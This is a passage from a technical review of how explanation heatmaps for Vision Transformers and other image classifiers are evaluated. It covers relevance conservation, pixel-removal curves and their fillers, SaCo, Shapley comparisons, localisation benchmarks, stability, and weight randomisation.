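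Nishankar and colleagues attribute the lost relevance to the gamma rule in the patch embedding and the convolutions. This explanation is not fully convincing, because they also state that the rule conserves relevance at every setting of γ, apart from what biases and the stabiliser absorb. Biases may therefore account for much of the loss, along with other constants such as the learned shifts in normalisation layers. PA-LRP's results for position embeddings show that a constant can absorb a substantial share of the relevance.

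On EfficientViT-B2, γ affects the total relevance, although it should affect only the map's appearance. With the plain epsilon rule, relevance grew sharply, and only the largest γ tested controlled this growth. Whether the total is meaningful therefore depends partly on γ.

The missing relevance makes individual values hard to interpret. Suppose the class score is 1, a patch has a relevance of 0.05, and a total of only 0.13 reaches the pixels. The patch's relevance is then 5% of the score but 38% of the relevance on the map. The 38% would be its true share only if all patches lost the same proportion of their relevance, which nobody has shown.

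Nishankar and colleagues compared the maps with Shapley values, as a check that doesn't depend on conservation. They divided 50 images into segments and estimated each segment's Shapley value from 64 random orders of adding the segments. The scores below are rank correlations, each with a 95% interval of about ±0.06.

| Method | Swin-T | PVT-v2 | EfficientViT-B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HiLRP | 0.528 | 0.531 | 0.417 |
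| Grad-CAM | 0.515 | 0.449 | 0.077 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.312 | 0.260 | 0.321 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.192 | 0.279 | 0.281 |
| Saliency | 0.214 | 0.137 | 0.240 |

HiLRP has the highest score in every column, but Nishankar and colleagues acknowledge that its lead over Grad-CAM is clear only on EfficientViT. Even there, HiLRP's interval slightly overlaps with that of SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Comparing the methods image by image might separate them better than comparing intervals.

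These results are encouraging for HiLRP's ranking of image regions, and are more direct evidence about that ranking than its conservation figures. They don't settle the choice between CP-LRP and AttnLRP, because the comparison included no relevance method besides HiLRP. A rank correlation also can't support the claim of conservation, because multiplying every value in a map by ten would leave the correlation unchanged.

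### Does conservation make a map faithful?

A map can give the whole class score to one pixel even if relevance is conserved at every layer. A rule that always passes a neuron's relevance to its first input would conserve the total, but the map would depend only on how the programmer had numbered the neurons. In the three-token example, a map could give the entire dog score of 1.0 to patch 1 and still have the right total, even though patch 1 lowers that score.

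Serious rules share the weakness of these contrived ones. AttnLRP's two answers for x₁x₂x₃ both add up to 24 but differ on which input matters most. More generally, You et al. point out that conservation doesn't guarantee consistent explanations of equivalent networks. A map can also rank locations well without conserving relevance. The naive AttnLRP maps have totals of 0 or 3.08, yet their brightest pixel falls on the object in 80% to 98% of images.

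Shapley values meet a version of the same requirement, because they add up to the difference between the score for the full image and the score for an empty one. They also satisfy other conditions, which rule out the one-pixel map. An input that never affects the output must get zero, and two inputs that always have the same effect must get equal shares. LRP doesn't impose such conditions on the whole network.

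Nishankar and colleagues still want conservation because it makes relevance values interpretable. If it holds, a relevance of 0.2 is one fifth of a class score of 1. A user can add up the relevance of the patches on a leash, compare it with the sum for the dog, and say how the method divided the score between them. If the total is arbitrary, only the ranking of the values is meaningful.

They also use the total to check for errors. This check takes almost no extra computation and can expose a normalisation layer that has no rule. A correct total doesn't show that the relevance is in the right place, but a total of zero shows that the map isn't a division of the score. The check also needs a limit on how far the total may be from 1. A limit strict enough to reject AttnLRP's 0.29 would also reject HiLRP on EfficientViT-B1 and MaxViT-S.

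## How do tests that remove pixels measure faithfulness?

A removal test checks whether a heatmap matches the network's behaviour, which conservation can't show. If the map marks the patches the network relies on, covering them should lower the class score quickly, and covering the dark patches should barely change it.

### Removal curves and the area between them

The tester ranks the pixels or patches by relevance, replaces them in that order with a filler such as grey, and records the network's output after each step. This procedure is often called pixel flipping. In the notation of *Uncovering the Structure of Explanation Quality with Spectral Analysis* (2025), i₁ is the most relevant feature, i₂ the next, and φ the network. The curve consists of the outputs

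φ(x with i₁, …, iₖ replaced),  k = 1, 2, …, d

As in the earlier masking tests, a small area under the curve is good when the test removes the most relevant pixels first, and a large area is good when it removes the least relevant first.

Here is an invented case, with accuracy in per cent. The column for random order shows what a map with no information would achieve.

| Pixels removed | Most relevant first | Random order | Least relevant first |
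|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 70 | 78 |
| 30% | 30 | 58 | 74 |
| 50% | 15 | 42 | 66 |
| 70% | 8 | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 2 | 8 | 22 |
| Area | 16.8 | 32.8 | 48.0 |

The area under each curve comes from averaging each pair of neighbouring accuracies, multiplying by the step width of 0.2, and adding the results. For the first column, this gives 9 + 4.5 + 2.3 + 1 = 16.8. The area between the two ordered curves is 48.0 − 16.8 = 31.2, of which 16.0 lies below the random curve and 15.2 above it.

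Unlike deletion, insertion starts with a fully covered image and uncovers the most relevant pixels first. An image with its most relevant 30% of pixels uncovered is the same as one with its least relevant 70% covered. If both tests use the same filler, the insertion curve is therefore the least-relevant-first removal curve reversed, and the insertion area minus the deletion area equals the area between the least-relevant-first and most-relevant-first removal curves.

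The result also depends on which output the test measures. If removing pixels lowers the probability of "dog" from 0.95 to 0.55, accuracy doesn't change, because "dog" is still the top class. A curve of probabilities or class scores shows the drop.

### What replaces a removed patch?

Networks are rarely trained on half-grey photographs, so the output may fall because the image looks unusual rather than because evidence was removed. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) calls this one of the most fatal flaws of pixel flipping. Its experiments on VGG-16, a convolutional network, included random masking, and it attributes the decline in output partly to lost information and partly to the isolation of the remaining pixels.

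The same problem appears in Vision Transformers. In *On the Faithfulness of Vision Transformer Explanations*, Wu, Kang and colleagues (2024) removed pixels from a photograph of a linnet classified by ViT-B. (Wu also led the TokenTM paper.) Removing the top-ranked 30% lowered the probability of "linnet" by more than 0.9, whether the pixels were ranked by Transformer Attribution, by raw attention or at random. The probability barely changed after that, so all three maps received a high score.

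A map can also do well in these tests by finding pixels whose removal disrupts the network. In the tests in *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), removing the pixels that integrated gradients ranked highest made the network's score drop by far the most steeply at first, but the score then levelled off. The review connects this to adversarial examples, in which small changes cause a network to make a wrong prediction without removing the evidence for the class.

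In the three-token example, the test result depends on how the tester removes a patch. Suppose a grey patch draws the same attention as the original and has a value of 0 for "dog". Covering patch 1 then raises the dog score by 0.2 and covering patch 2 lowers it by 0.9, which matches CP-LRP's relevances. If the tester drops patch 1's token instead, the score rises by 1.2, as before, so CP-LRP misses most of the effect. The map is the same in both tests, and neither covering a patch nor dropping its token is the only correct way to remove it.

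Blücher, Vielhaben and Strodthoff (2024), in *Decoupling Pixel Flipping and Occlusion Strategy for Consistent XAI Benchmarks*, measured how such choices affect rankings of explanation methods. They built 40 versions of the test from two ResNet-50 networks, four sizes of image region and five fillers:

- the mean colour of the dataset
- a piece of a random training image
- a single colour from the image itself
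- a simple inpainting from the surrounding pixels
- an inpainting by a diffusion model, which generates plausible content.

On 100 ImageNet images, the 40 versions of the test produced 17 different rankings of the methods when the most relevant regions were removed first and 23 when the least relevant were removed first. For example, when pieces of training images filled the gaps, integrated gradients beat both LRP and saliency with the most relevant regions removed first and lost to both with the least relevant removed first. Both results reversed when the diffusion model filled the gaps. Blücher and colleagues point out that someone who wanted to promote a method could pick the version in which it does best.

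One study compared fillers by removing regions at random and tracking the probability of the original class. The choice of filler affected this probability more than the size or shape of the regions or the choice of network. Diffusion kept the probability highest. Filling the regions with pieces of training images lowered it sharply, apparently because the pieces, though natural themselves, didn't match the rest of the picture. Fillers can also bias the network toward other classes, such as "checkerboard", an effect known as missingness bias.

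The two ResNet-50s had the same architecture but reacted very differently to plain-coloured patches. One had been trained with heavy image augmentation and still recognised the class when much of the image was covered. A filler that is harmless for one network may therefore disrupt another's predictions.

### Can Vision Transformers simply skip a patch?

Tests on a Vision Transformer can remove a patch by leaving its token out of the input, as the SkipPLUS tests do, so no artificial pixels enter the network. The remaining tokens keep their own position embeddings. This method doesn't work on convolutional networks. Most hierarchical transformers would also need changes, because they merge 2 × 2 groups of tokens, which requires a complete grid.

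Blücher and colleagues compared token dropping with diffusion inpainting on a Vision Transformer. The two methods had closely matching effects on the probability of the original class and produced similar activations inside the network. The researchers argue that this supports diffusion inpainting, but it equally supports token dropping, which takes far less computation.

Still, a network's tolerance of missing patches changes what the test can detect. Suppose that in the invented case, the curve for random removal had an area of 60 out of a possible 80. A perfect map could then improve on random removal by up to 60 points when the most relevant pixels go first, but by only 20 when the least relevant go first, so good and mediocre maps would score similarly in the second test. If a network fails after a few random removals, the first test has the smaller range instead.

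The results on the 40 versions of ResNet-50 fit this reasoning. A larger area under the random curve came with a wider spread between methods when the most relevant regions were removed first (a correlation of 0.88) and a narrower spread when the least relevant were removed first (−0.92).

This is a reason to use the area between the curves, which Blücher and colleagues call symmetric relevance gain. The random curve cancels in the subtraction, so its height no longer limits the score. With this measure, the 40 versions gave only seven rankings, which differed in the order of neighbouring or low-ranked methods. The variance of LRP's score across versions was 0.0005, compared with 0.0110 and 0.0128 for the one-sided gains.

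However, agreement among the 40 tests doesn't show that they are correct, since tests can agree because they share a fault. The area between the curves still comes from artificial images, and none of the 40 versions included a Vision Transformer. The 2026 comparison by Buratti and colleagues offers some evidence on ViT-Base, because it reports insertion–deletion scores for three fillers. The top three methods kept their order with all three, but ViT-CX, a masking method, ranked ninth of eleven with the mean colour and fourth with random values. If the score is the difference between the insertion and deletion areas, as its name suggests, subtracting the curves does not remove the filler's influence in Vision Transformers.

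### Retraining, and images with real gaps

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed ROAR (remove and retrain), another way to deal with the problem of unnatural images. The tester greys out the pixels that a heatmap method ranks highest, for example the top 30%, in every training and test image, then trains a new network on these images and measures its accuracy. Because the new network was trained on images with grey areas, a fall in accuracy is better evidence that the covering removed useful information.

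But the heatmaps explain the original network, not the new one. If the original classifier recognised dogs by their leashes, a faithful map would mark the leashes. The new network, trained on images without them, would learn to recognise the dogs themselves and might be just as accurate. ROAR would then give a faithful map a poor score, because it measures how much information about the label is found only in the marked pixels, not whether the original network used those pixels.

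The shape of a covered area can also reveal the class, since a dog-shaped hole suggests a dog. Blücher and colleagues saw a related effect without retraining. With simple fillers, the original class stayed more probable when the removed regions followed object outlines than when they were squares.

ROAR also requires a lot of computation. Comparing eight methods at five levels of removal takes 40 training runs, even without repeats. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* identifies prohibitive computational demands and conflicting rankings as problems with existing removal tests. A variant that needs less computation trains one network on images with a single patch deleted, explains that same network, and then deletes one patch at a time. The test images then resemble the training images, and the position of the gap carries no information about the class.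 However, single deletions, like leave-one-out, underrate redundant patches.

*FunnyBirds* (Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, 2023) uses synthetic birds with removable parts, so it needs no filler. When the beak is removed, the image is still complete, with no grey rectangle where the beak was. This makes the effect of a part much easier to interpret, but a method that works on artificial birds may not work on photographs, where parts cannot be removed so cleanly.

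### Do the relevance values have the right size?

A removal curve depends only on how a map ranks the pixels. For example, one map might give four patches 90%, 5%, 3% and 2% of the relevance, and another might give the same patches 27%, 26%, 24% and 23%. Both maps produce the same curve, although they give the first patch very different shares of the relevance.

Wu and colleagues designed their Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo) to take these differences into account. It sorts the pixels from most to least relevant and divides them into K groups of equal size, usually ten. For each group Gᵢ, it adds up the pixels' relevance to get s(Gᵢ), then replaces the group with the image's mean colour and measures the fall in the predicted class's probability. All the other groups stay in place, so the effect of one group doesn't depend on which groups were replaced before it.

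Next, it compares every pair of groups. The pair's weight is the difference in relevance, s(Gᵢ) − s(Gⱼ), where Gᵢ is the more relevant group. The weight counts as positive if removing Gᵢ causes at least as large a fall as removing Gⱼ, and as negative otherwise:

SaCo = Σ (±1) · [s(Gᵢ) − s(Gⱼ)] / Σ |s(Gᵢ) − s(Gⱼ)|

The result lies between −1 and 1. For example, three groups might have relevances of 6, 3 and 1, and falls of 0.30, 0.05 and 0.10. The pairs contribute 3, 5 and −2, so the coefficient is 6/10 = 0.6. If the middle group had a relevance of 1.1, the wrongly ordered pair would subtract only 0.1 and the coefficient would rise to 0.98.

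Wu and colleagues tested ten explanation methods on ViT-B, ViT-L and DeiT-B, using CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. These are the ImageNet results, averaged over the three networks:

| Method | 5 groups | 10 groups | 20 groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAE | 0.604 | 0.456 | 0.365 |
| Transformer Attribution | 0.568 | 0.390 | 0.291 |
| AttCAT | 0.318 | 0.363 | 0.362 |
| Partial LRP | 0.463 | 0.307 | 0.228 |
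| Rollout | 0.337 | 0.245 | 0.196 |
| Last-layer attention | 0.320 | 0.184 | 0.141 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.159 | 0.165 | 0.179 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.166 | 0.114 | 0.100 |
| CP-LRP | 0.054 | 0.016 | −0.020 |
| LRP | 0.025 | 0.012 | 0.005 |

With ten groups, multiplying last-layer attention by its gradient raised the coefficient from 0.184 to 0.378. Combining the layers as well raised it to 0.456.

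The number of groups affects the results more than the paper suggests. When the number rises from five to twenty, Transformer Attribution loses almost half its score, and AttCAT moves from sixth place to a close second. The paper describes the decline in scores as slight for most methods.

Random maps scored close to zero, as expected, because a random map is equally likely to put each pair in either order. Under four one-sided removal scores, random maps sometimes beat Transformer Attribution, partial LRP and AttCAT. Integrated gradients was best on the three scores that removed the most relevant pixels first and worst on the one that removed the least relevant first. These results are good reasons to distrust one-sided scores, but not the area between the curves, which is also zero on average for a random map.

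SaCo's rank correlations with the older scores were only 0.18 to 0.22, while the older scores had an average correlation of 0.48 with one another. Wu and colleagues take this as a sign that the older scores don't adequately measure faithfulness. The low correlations show that SaCo measures something different, but they don't establish which measurement is right.

CP-LRP scores about the same as a random map on SaCo, but in the AttnLRP comparison its original version scored almost as well as GAE and far above random order. SaCo weights pairs by their difference in relevance, so a few extreme values in a noisy map may dominate the result. The low SaCo score is also weak evidence about how CP-LRP performs with the gamma rule.

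SaCo only partly tests the sizes of the relevances. It uses those sizes but only the order of the falls, so it treats a fall of 0.30 compared with one of 0.29 the same as a fall of 0.30 compared with one of 0.01. Doubling every relevance, or adding the same amount to every pixel, leaves the coefficient unchanged. SaCo therefore can't show whether a relevance of 0.2 corresponds to a fifth of the class score.

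### Does positive relevance mean support?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, instead check whether the sign of the relevance is correct. Their test removes the feature with the largest absolute relevance and measures the change in the predicted class's probability. The map fails on that input if the relevance is positive but the probability rises, or if the relevance is negative but the probability falls. The score is the share of inputs on which the map fails, so lower is better.

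In the three-token example, raw attention fails for "dog" because it ranks patch 1 highest and removing that patch raises the dog score. Transformer Attribution gives patch 1 the wrong sign but still passes because it gives patch 2 the largest value. The test checks only the top-ranked feature for each input, so it can't detect errors further down the ranking.

Liu and colleagues applied the test to nine methods on text tasks and on questions about pictures. They removed words or image regions in three ways (deleting them, blocking attention to them, or replacing them with a blank) and averaged the results. The table shows the share of failures for raw attention and three ways of adding the gradient:

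| Map | Yelp reviews | AG News | Questions about pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Attention × gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Attention × absolute gradient | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

The size and the sign of the gradient each help, and using both removes most of the failures. Conventional removal scores hardly differed between inputs that passed and inputs that failed. Liu and colleagues suggest that those scores cover so many features that an error in the top one barely changes them. They also found more failures as they added layers to their text models, which is a reason for caution with a twelve-block Vision Transformer.

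Papers don't always give a baseline for the share of failures. If 20% of an image's patches lower the class score, a map of random positive numbers will fail about 20% of the time. On ViT-Base and ImageNet, Buratti and colleagues measured failure rates for AttnLRP of 0.20 with random filler, 0.23 with the mean colour and 0.27 with black. It is hard to tell how bad these rates are without a random map in the same table.

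Some tests discard the sign of the relevance. In their 2026 benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues take the absolute value of every relevance, then rescale each map to run from 0 to 1. This puts very different methods on a common scale, but a patch with a relevance of −0.5 then counts as strongly as one with 0.5, so a signed map gets no credit for distinguishing patches that oppose the class from those that support it.

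### Random subsets and random orders

Faithfulness Correlation, which Bhatt and colleagues proposed in 2020, uses random sets of pixels instead of following the map's ranking. The tester adds up the relevance of the pixels in a set, replaces them and records the fall in the output. After many repetitions with different sets, the score is the correlation between the summed relevances and the falls in output. A map whose relevances are proportional to the pixels' true effects would score 1 if those effects added up.

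Tests that remove pixels often don't measure faithfulness. Suppose that either of two patches is enough to identify a dog. Removing one leaves the score unchanged, but removing both lowers it by 1. To predict all three results, each patch would need a relevance of 0 and the two relevances would need to sum to 1, which is impossible. A relevance map can therefore lose points because of an interaction that separate values for each patch can't express.

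The score also depends on how much the tester removes and how often. Nishankar and colleagues replace 224 features at a time, less than half a per cent of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image. Such a small change keeps the image close to a natural one, but the fall in the network's output may be tiny and a poor guide to the effect of losing a whole patch. They use 20 random sets per image, while the software's default is 100. With 20 sets, a heatmap unrelated to the network's behaviour would typically score between about −0.23 and 0.23 on a single image. Averaging over their 1,000 images removes most of this noise from the final score, but not from the score of any one heatmap.

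Shapley values deal with interactions by averaging a patch's effect over every order in which the patches can appear. If v(S) is the output when only the patches in S are visible, the Shapley value of patch i among n patches is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where the sum runs over every set S that doesn't contain i. In the example of the two sufficient patches, whichever appears first adds 1 and the other adds nothing, so each receives 0.5. The tester can then compare a heatmap's ranking with that of the Shapley values, as in the HiLRP study.

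Even with segments in place of patches and only a sample of the orders, the test needs a lot of computation. With 25 segments and 64 orders, it takes about 1,600 runs of the network per image. Blücher and colleagues used 25 segments to make sure that their Shapley values had converged.

Shapley values are unique only after the tester chooses how to represent a missing patch. For "dog" in the three-token example, dropping tokens gives −0.92 for patch 1 and 1.22 for patch 2. The earlier grey filler gives −0.20 and 0.90, which again match CP-LRP's relevances. The same map can therefore agree perfectly or poorly with Shapley values, depending on the choice. The averaging also gives every level of coverage equal weight, so about half of the comparisons use images that are mostly missing. A filler that works for one small patch may not work for those images.

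On a standard ResNet-50, Shapley values had the largest area between the curves (0.47, against 0.35 for LRP) when they used the same filler as the removal test. With the worst mismatched filler, they still scored 0.40. Matching the fillers helps a method that is itself based on removal, but it didn't determine the ranking in this experiment.

### Why can't scores from different papers share a table?

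AttnLRP has an area between the curves of 6.19 on ViT-Base in its own paper, an insertion–deletion score of 0.29 on ViT-Base in the GradSkip paper, and areas of 10.8 and 52.2 on DeiT-Base in the PA-LRP paper. These numbers can't be compared to judge whether the method got better or worse, because the first comes from class scores, which have no upper limit, the second probably from probabilities, and the last two from accuracies.

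Converting the units wouldn't make the papers' scores comparable, because the papers also differ in their images, fillers and tuning, and sometimes in whether they remove pixels or whole patches. The range of removal that each score covers matters too. In the invented case, the areas cover 80% of the image, so dividing them by 0.8 turns 16.8 and 48.0 into average accuracies of 21 and 60 from the same measurements.

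Papers can use the same name for different measures. Liu and colleagues use "comprehensiveness" for the fall after removing the most relevant features, so higher is better. Wu and colleagues use it for the effect of removing the least relevant pixels, so lower is better. Combining the two sets of scores would therefore favor the wrong maps.

Ranks can't be compared across papers either. AttnLRP came first in its own comparison but only joint seventh in GradSkip's ViT-Base results when the mean colour replaced the removed pixels. Nishankar and colleagues attribute such conflicts to inconsistent fillers, datasets and masking thresholds, and ran 13 methods under one fixed set-up to avoid them. Comparing a new method with published ones likewise requires rerunning the old methods on the same network, images and filler, and including a random map in the comparison.

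## What do localisation scores and control tests add?

Localisation tests leave the image unchanged, so they avoid the choice of filler that complicates removal tests. But they check the map against the marked object, not against the network. Control tests make a change whose effect the tester can predict, then check whether the map changes as expected. The change might be scrambling the network's weights, explaining a different class or removing part of a synthetic bird.

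### Three localisation scores

The pointing game uses only the brightest pixel of the map. The map scores a hit if this pixel lies inside the object's marked region, which may be its exact outline or the smallest box around it. A method's score is the share of images with a hit.

The segmentation test, which Chefer, Gur and Wolf used in 2021, measures the overlap between the outline and all pixels above the map's average.

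The energy score, also called the energy-based pointing game, needs no cut-off. It is the share of the map's relevance that lies inside the outline. If R_p is the relevance of pixel p and M is the set of pixels inside the outline,

energy score = Σ R_p over p in M / Σ R_p over all p

Suppose an image has ten patches and the object fills two of them. A map gives those two patches relevance of 0.30 and 0.15, one background patch 0.20 and the other seven 0.05 each. The brightest patch is on the object, so the pointing game records a hit. Three patches exceed the average of 0.10, and two of them are on the object, so the overlap is 2/3. The energy score is only 0.45, compared with a baseline of 0.2 for a map that gives every patch the same relevance.

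### Thirteen methods on eight networks

In their August 2026 benchmark, Nishankar and colleagues tested 13 explanation methods on eight networks, using 1,000 validation images from ImageNet-S, a version of ImageNet with object outlines. The networks were ResNet-50, which is convolutional; ViT-B/16; the hierarchical models Swin-B, PVT-v2 and MaxViT-S; MobileViT-v2, which combines convolutions with attention; and two sizes of EfficientViT, which uses linear attention. They computed each map for the class that the network predicted.

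Some of the methods are new here. RISE, Occlusion and LIME mask parts of the image and record how the output changes. VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the image, where SmoothGrad takes the mean. GradientSHAP is a relative of integrated gradients, and Grad-CAM++ replaces Grad-CAM's simple average of gradients with a weighted one. These are the results on ViT-B/16:

| Method | Pointing (higher is better) | Energy (higher is better) | Sensitivity to small changes (lower is better) |
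|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 0.56 | 1.94 |
| LIME | 0.87 | – | 1.68 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| AttnLRP | 0.83 | – | 0.93 |
| VarGrad | 0.76 | 0.40 | 16.41 |
| Occlusion | 0.76 | – | 1.00 |
| RISE | 0.73 | – | 0.19 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.70 | – | 1.42 |
| Saliency | 0.65 | 0.30 | 2.69 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.64 | – | 1.11 |
| Input × gradient | 0.64 | 0.31 | 3.29 |
| Rollout | 0.64 | – | 0.09 |
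| Grad-CAM++ | 0.49 | 0.44 | 17.18 |

The pointing scores look high because the target boxes cover 59% of the image on average, so even a random point scored 0.61. With 1,000 images, the margin of error is about ±0.03, so rollout, at 0.64, did hardly better than chance. AttnLRP clearly did better than chance but worse than Grad-CAM.

The outlines cover only 18% of the image on average, so a high energy score is much harder to get by luck. No method scored above 0.60 on any network. Nishankar and colleagues therefore treat the energy score as their main localisation measure. They computed it for only six methods, all based on gradients or Grad-CAM, so we can't tell from the benchmark how AttnLRP or rollout would rank on the better of its two scores.

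The ranking of Grad-CAM++ depends heavily on the choice of score. On ViT-B/16, its brightest pixel lands in the box less often than a random point does, yet it has the second-highest energy score. The pointing game uses only the brightest pixel, so one misplaced peak can cause a miss even when most of the relevance is in a reasonable place.

Nishankar and colleagues also conclude that Grad-CAM's lead is largely a product of the box. This is true for some networks but not for ViT-B/16:

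| Network | Grad-CAM, pointing | Grad-CAM, energy | VarGrad, energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM fails on the larger EfficientViT by both scores. The HiLRP paper, by the same first author, attributes this to a missing spatial feature map, but the benchmark team found a normal 7 × 7 grid. Features on this grid vary about half as much from place to place as Swin's (measured on 20 images). Linear attention has mixed information from the whole image into every location, so the peak of the Grad-CAM map no longer marks the object.

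### How far do the rankings transfer?

The methods' pointing-game rankings had an average correlation of 0.35 between networks (95% interval 0.21 to 0.48), where 1 would mean the same ranking on every network. Between ResNet-50 and the larger EfficientViT, the correlation was 0.17. A good localisation score on a convolutional network is therefore weak evidence that a method will localise well on a transformer. These correlations exclude AttnLRP and rollout, which were limited to ViT-B/16.

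The networks also differ in size, from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so the differences in the benchmark may not all come from architecture, as its authors acknowledge. According to the paper, every score uses all 1,000 images, but all 33 pointing scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and the smaller EfficientViT are multiples of 0.02. Fifty images would produce this pattern, but with 1,000, only about half the scores should be multiples of 0.02. If these columns do come from 50 images, their margins of error are as large as ±0.14, and noise explains part of the low correlation. The ViT-B/16 column doesn't have this pattern.

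The two faithfulness measures barely distinguished the methods. Average Faithfulness Correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085 over the whole grid and from −0.027 to 0.023 on ViT-B/16. A statistical test showed no consistent ranking of the methods across the networks (p = 0.57). Nishankar and colleagues call the averages noise because they are smaller than the variation between individual images. But if the true value were zero, an average over 1,000 images should stay within about ±0.015. Averages outside that range are therefore either real effects on particular networks or based on fewer images.

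The other measure, Faithfulness Estimate, removes 448 features at a time. On ViT-B/16, RISE (0.089) and Occlusion (0.079) scored highest, perhaps only because they use masking, as the test does. AttnLRP scored −0.025 and rollout −0.120. Differences between methods fell just short of significance after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055), so the result is inconclusive.

AttnLRP may perform better than these figures indicate. Taking absolute values removes the signs of its relevance scores, and the paper's summary of the method lists the rules for the softmax and matrix products but not the crucial gamma rule.

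### Stability under small changes

The last column of the ViT-B/16 table gives Max-Sensitivity, the largest change in the map across slight perturbations of the image (three in this benchmark). Rollout was by far the most stable method, with a score of 0.090.

Rollout's stability is less impressive than it sounds. Vukadin and colleagues point out that a map that is the same for every image is perfectly stable. Rollout's maps are fairly close to flat, so there is little in them to change. On the benchmark's measure of concentration, rollout scored 0.126 and AttnLRP 0.692.

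Rollout's first place also depends on the measure. Vukadin and colleagues used the local Lipschitz estimate, which is the largest change found in the map relative to the change in the image. On ViT-Base, rollout scored 1.064, the second-least stable of eight results. Even last-layer attention was more stable, at 0.540. The only result common to both tests is that Grad-CAM++ is very unstable.

Grad-CAM++ is unstable because it weights each location by a fraction whose denominator combines second and third derivatives of the class score. With global attention, these terms can nearly cancel, and dividing by the small remainder produces huge weights. In a repeat on 100 images, its sensitivity on ViT-B/16 had a median of 2.0, a mean of 18.1 and a maximum of 523. Ordinary Grad-CAM averaged 0.27 in the same repeat, compared with 1.94 in the main results, because the code and the exact layer differed.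 This change makes Grad-CAM more stable than AttnLRP, whereas it was less stable in the main results.

A small perturbation can change how the network reaches its answer without changing the answer. A faithful map should then change too, so instability isn't always a fault. Stability is most useful for comparing maps that have already passed other tests.

### When a well-placed map is wrong

In their work on HiLRP, Nishankar and colleagues tested a fixed map, the same for every image, with a bright spot in the centre that fades towards the edges. Because the objects in the dataset are mostly large and central, this map scored close to the maximum in the pointing game and beat most real methods on average precision. On EfficientViT, HiLRP had a pointing score of 0.97 and Grad-CAM had 0.55. This shows that Grad-CAM fails there, but it can't show that HiLRP's map reflects the network.

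A relevance map that marks the background may still be faithful, so the marking alone is not a reason to reject it. *Optimizing Relevance Maps of Vision Transformers Improves Robustness* (Chefer, Schwartz and Wolf, 2022) shows examples in which a DeiT model labels a bus in snow as a snowplough and a lemon on grass as a golf ball. In the first example, marking the snow is faithful if the snow led the model to choose "snowplough".

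Chefer and colleagues offer an indirect test of whether a network uses background such as the snow. They retrained networks so that their GAE maps moved onto the object, then checked whether the networks classified images with unfamiliar backgrounds more accurately. Moving the maps should not help if they are unrelated to what the networks use.

The training loss has three parts. With R as the map, scaled from 0 to 1, the first part is the mean square of R over the background, which pushes relevance there towards 0. The second pushes R towards 1 on the object. The third raises the probability of the class the network already predicts, to keep its answers from drifting. The total is

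L = 1.6 L_background + 0.24 L_object + 0.2 L_class

The object term has a small weight because forcing relevance onto the whole object would stop the network from concentrating on the object's distinctive features. Training used only 1,500 images, three from each of 500 classes. The results below show accuracy, in percent, for ViT-Base and for two versions that each leave out one part of the loss.

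| Test images | Original | Fine-tuned | No background term | No object term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 81.5 | 80.3 | 81.5 | 80.2 |
| ImageNet-A (photographs that fool classifiers) | 16.0 | 24.1 | 19.1 | 24.1 |
| ObjectNet (unusual views and settings) | 35.1 | 42.2 | 39.7 | 41.8 |
| ImageNet-R (art and other renditions) | 33.8 | 36.3 | 35.9 | 34.3 |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 35.4 | 36.2 | 36.4 | 35.2 |

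Accuracy rose most on photographs with misleading or unusual settings and least on sketches, which often have no background. Removing the background term eliminated much of the gain on ImageNet-A, while removing the object term did not reduce it. Across seven models, accuracy rose by an average of 5.8 points on ImageNet-A and 5.0 on ObjectNet, and fell by 0.8 on ImageNet. Classes absent from the fine-tuning images gained about as much on the unfamiliar datasets as those that were present.

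This pattern is decent evidence that background relevance in a GAE map reflects some real reliance on the background. A rival method that penalises the plain pixel gradient on the background raised ViT-Base to only 18.9 on ImageNet-A and 38.1 on ObjectNet, so the GAE map also seems to be the better means of reducing that reliance. The experiment is weaker evidence about individual maps. Its ablations remove one term at a time, and none uses outlines from the wrong images, which would show how much of the gain comes from fine-tuning itself.

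The segmentation scores can't count as further support, because the training directly optimised the overlap with object outlines, which rose from 58.3 to 65.8 mIoU on ViT-Base. Across the seven original models, those with better localisation tended to be less robust (rank correlation −0.89). DeiT-Base had the best overlap (61.6) but only 12.9% accuracy on ImageNet-A, while the largest of the models trained with heavy augmentation had the worst overlap (43.6) and the best accuracy (34.7%). Seven models that also differ in size and training can't establish a rule, but they do show that a classifier can be unreliable even when its relevance map falls on the object.

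### Scrambling the weights

A map that explains a trained network should change when the network loses what it has learned. In 2018, Adebayo and colleagues tested this by replacing the weights of a convolutional network with random ones, starting at the output layer and working down, and comparing the map at each stage with the original. Maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM changed, but those from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients during the backward pass, barely changed while the upper layers were being randomised. They still outlined the object, much as an edge detector would.

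For Vision Transformers, part of the result can be predicted without an experiment. Rollout and last-layer attention don't depend on the final linear layer, so scrambling it leaves their maps unchanged, even though the network now gives random answers. GAE and Transformer Attribution multiply by the gradient of the class score, which depends on that layer, so their maps would normally change.

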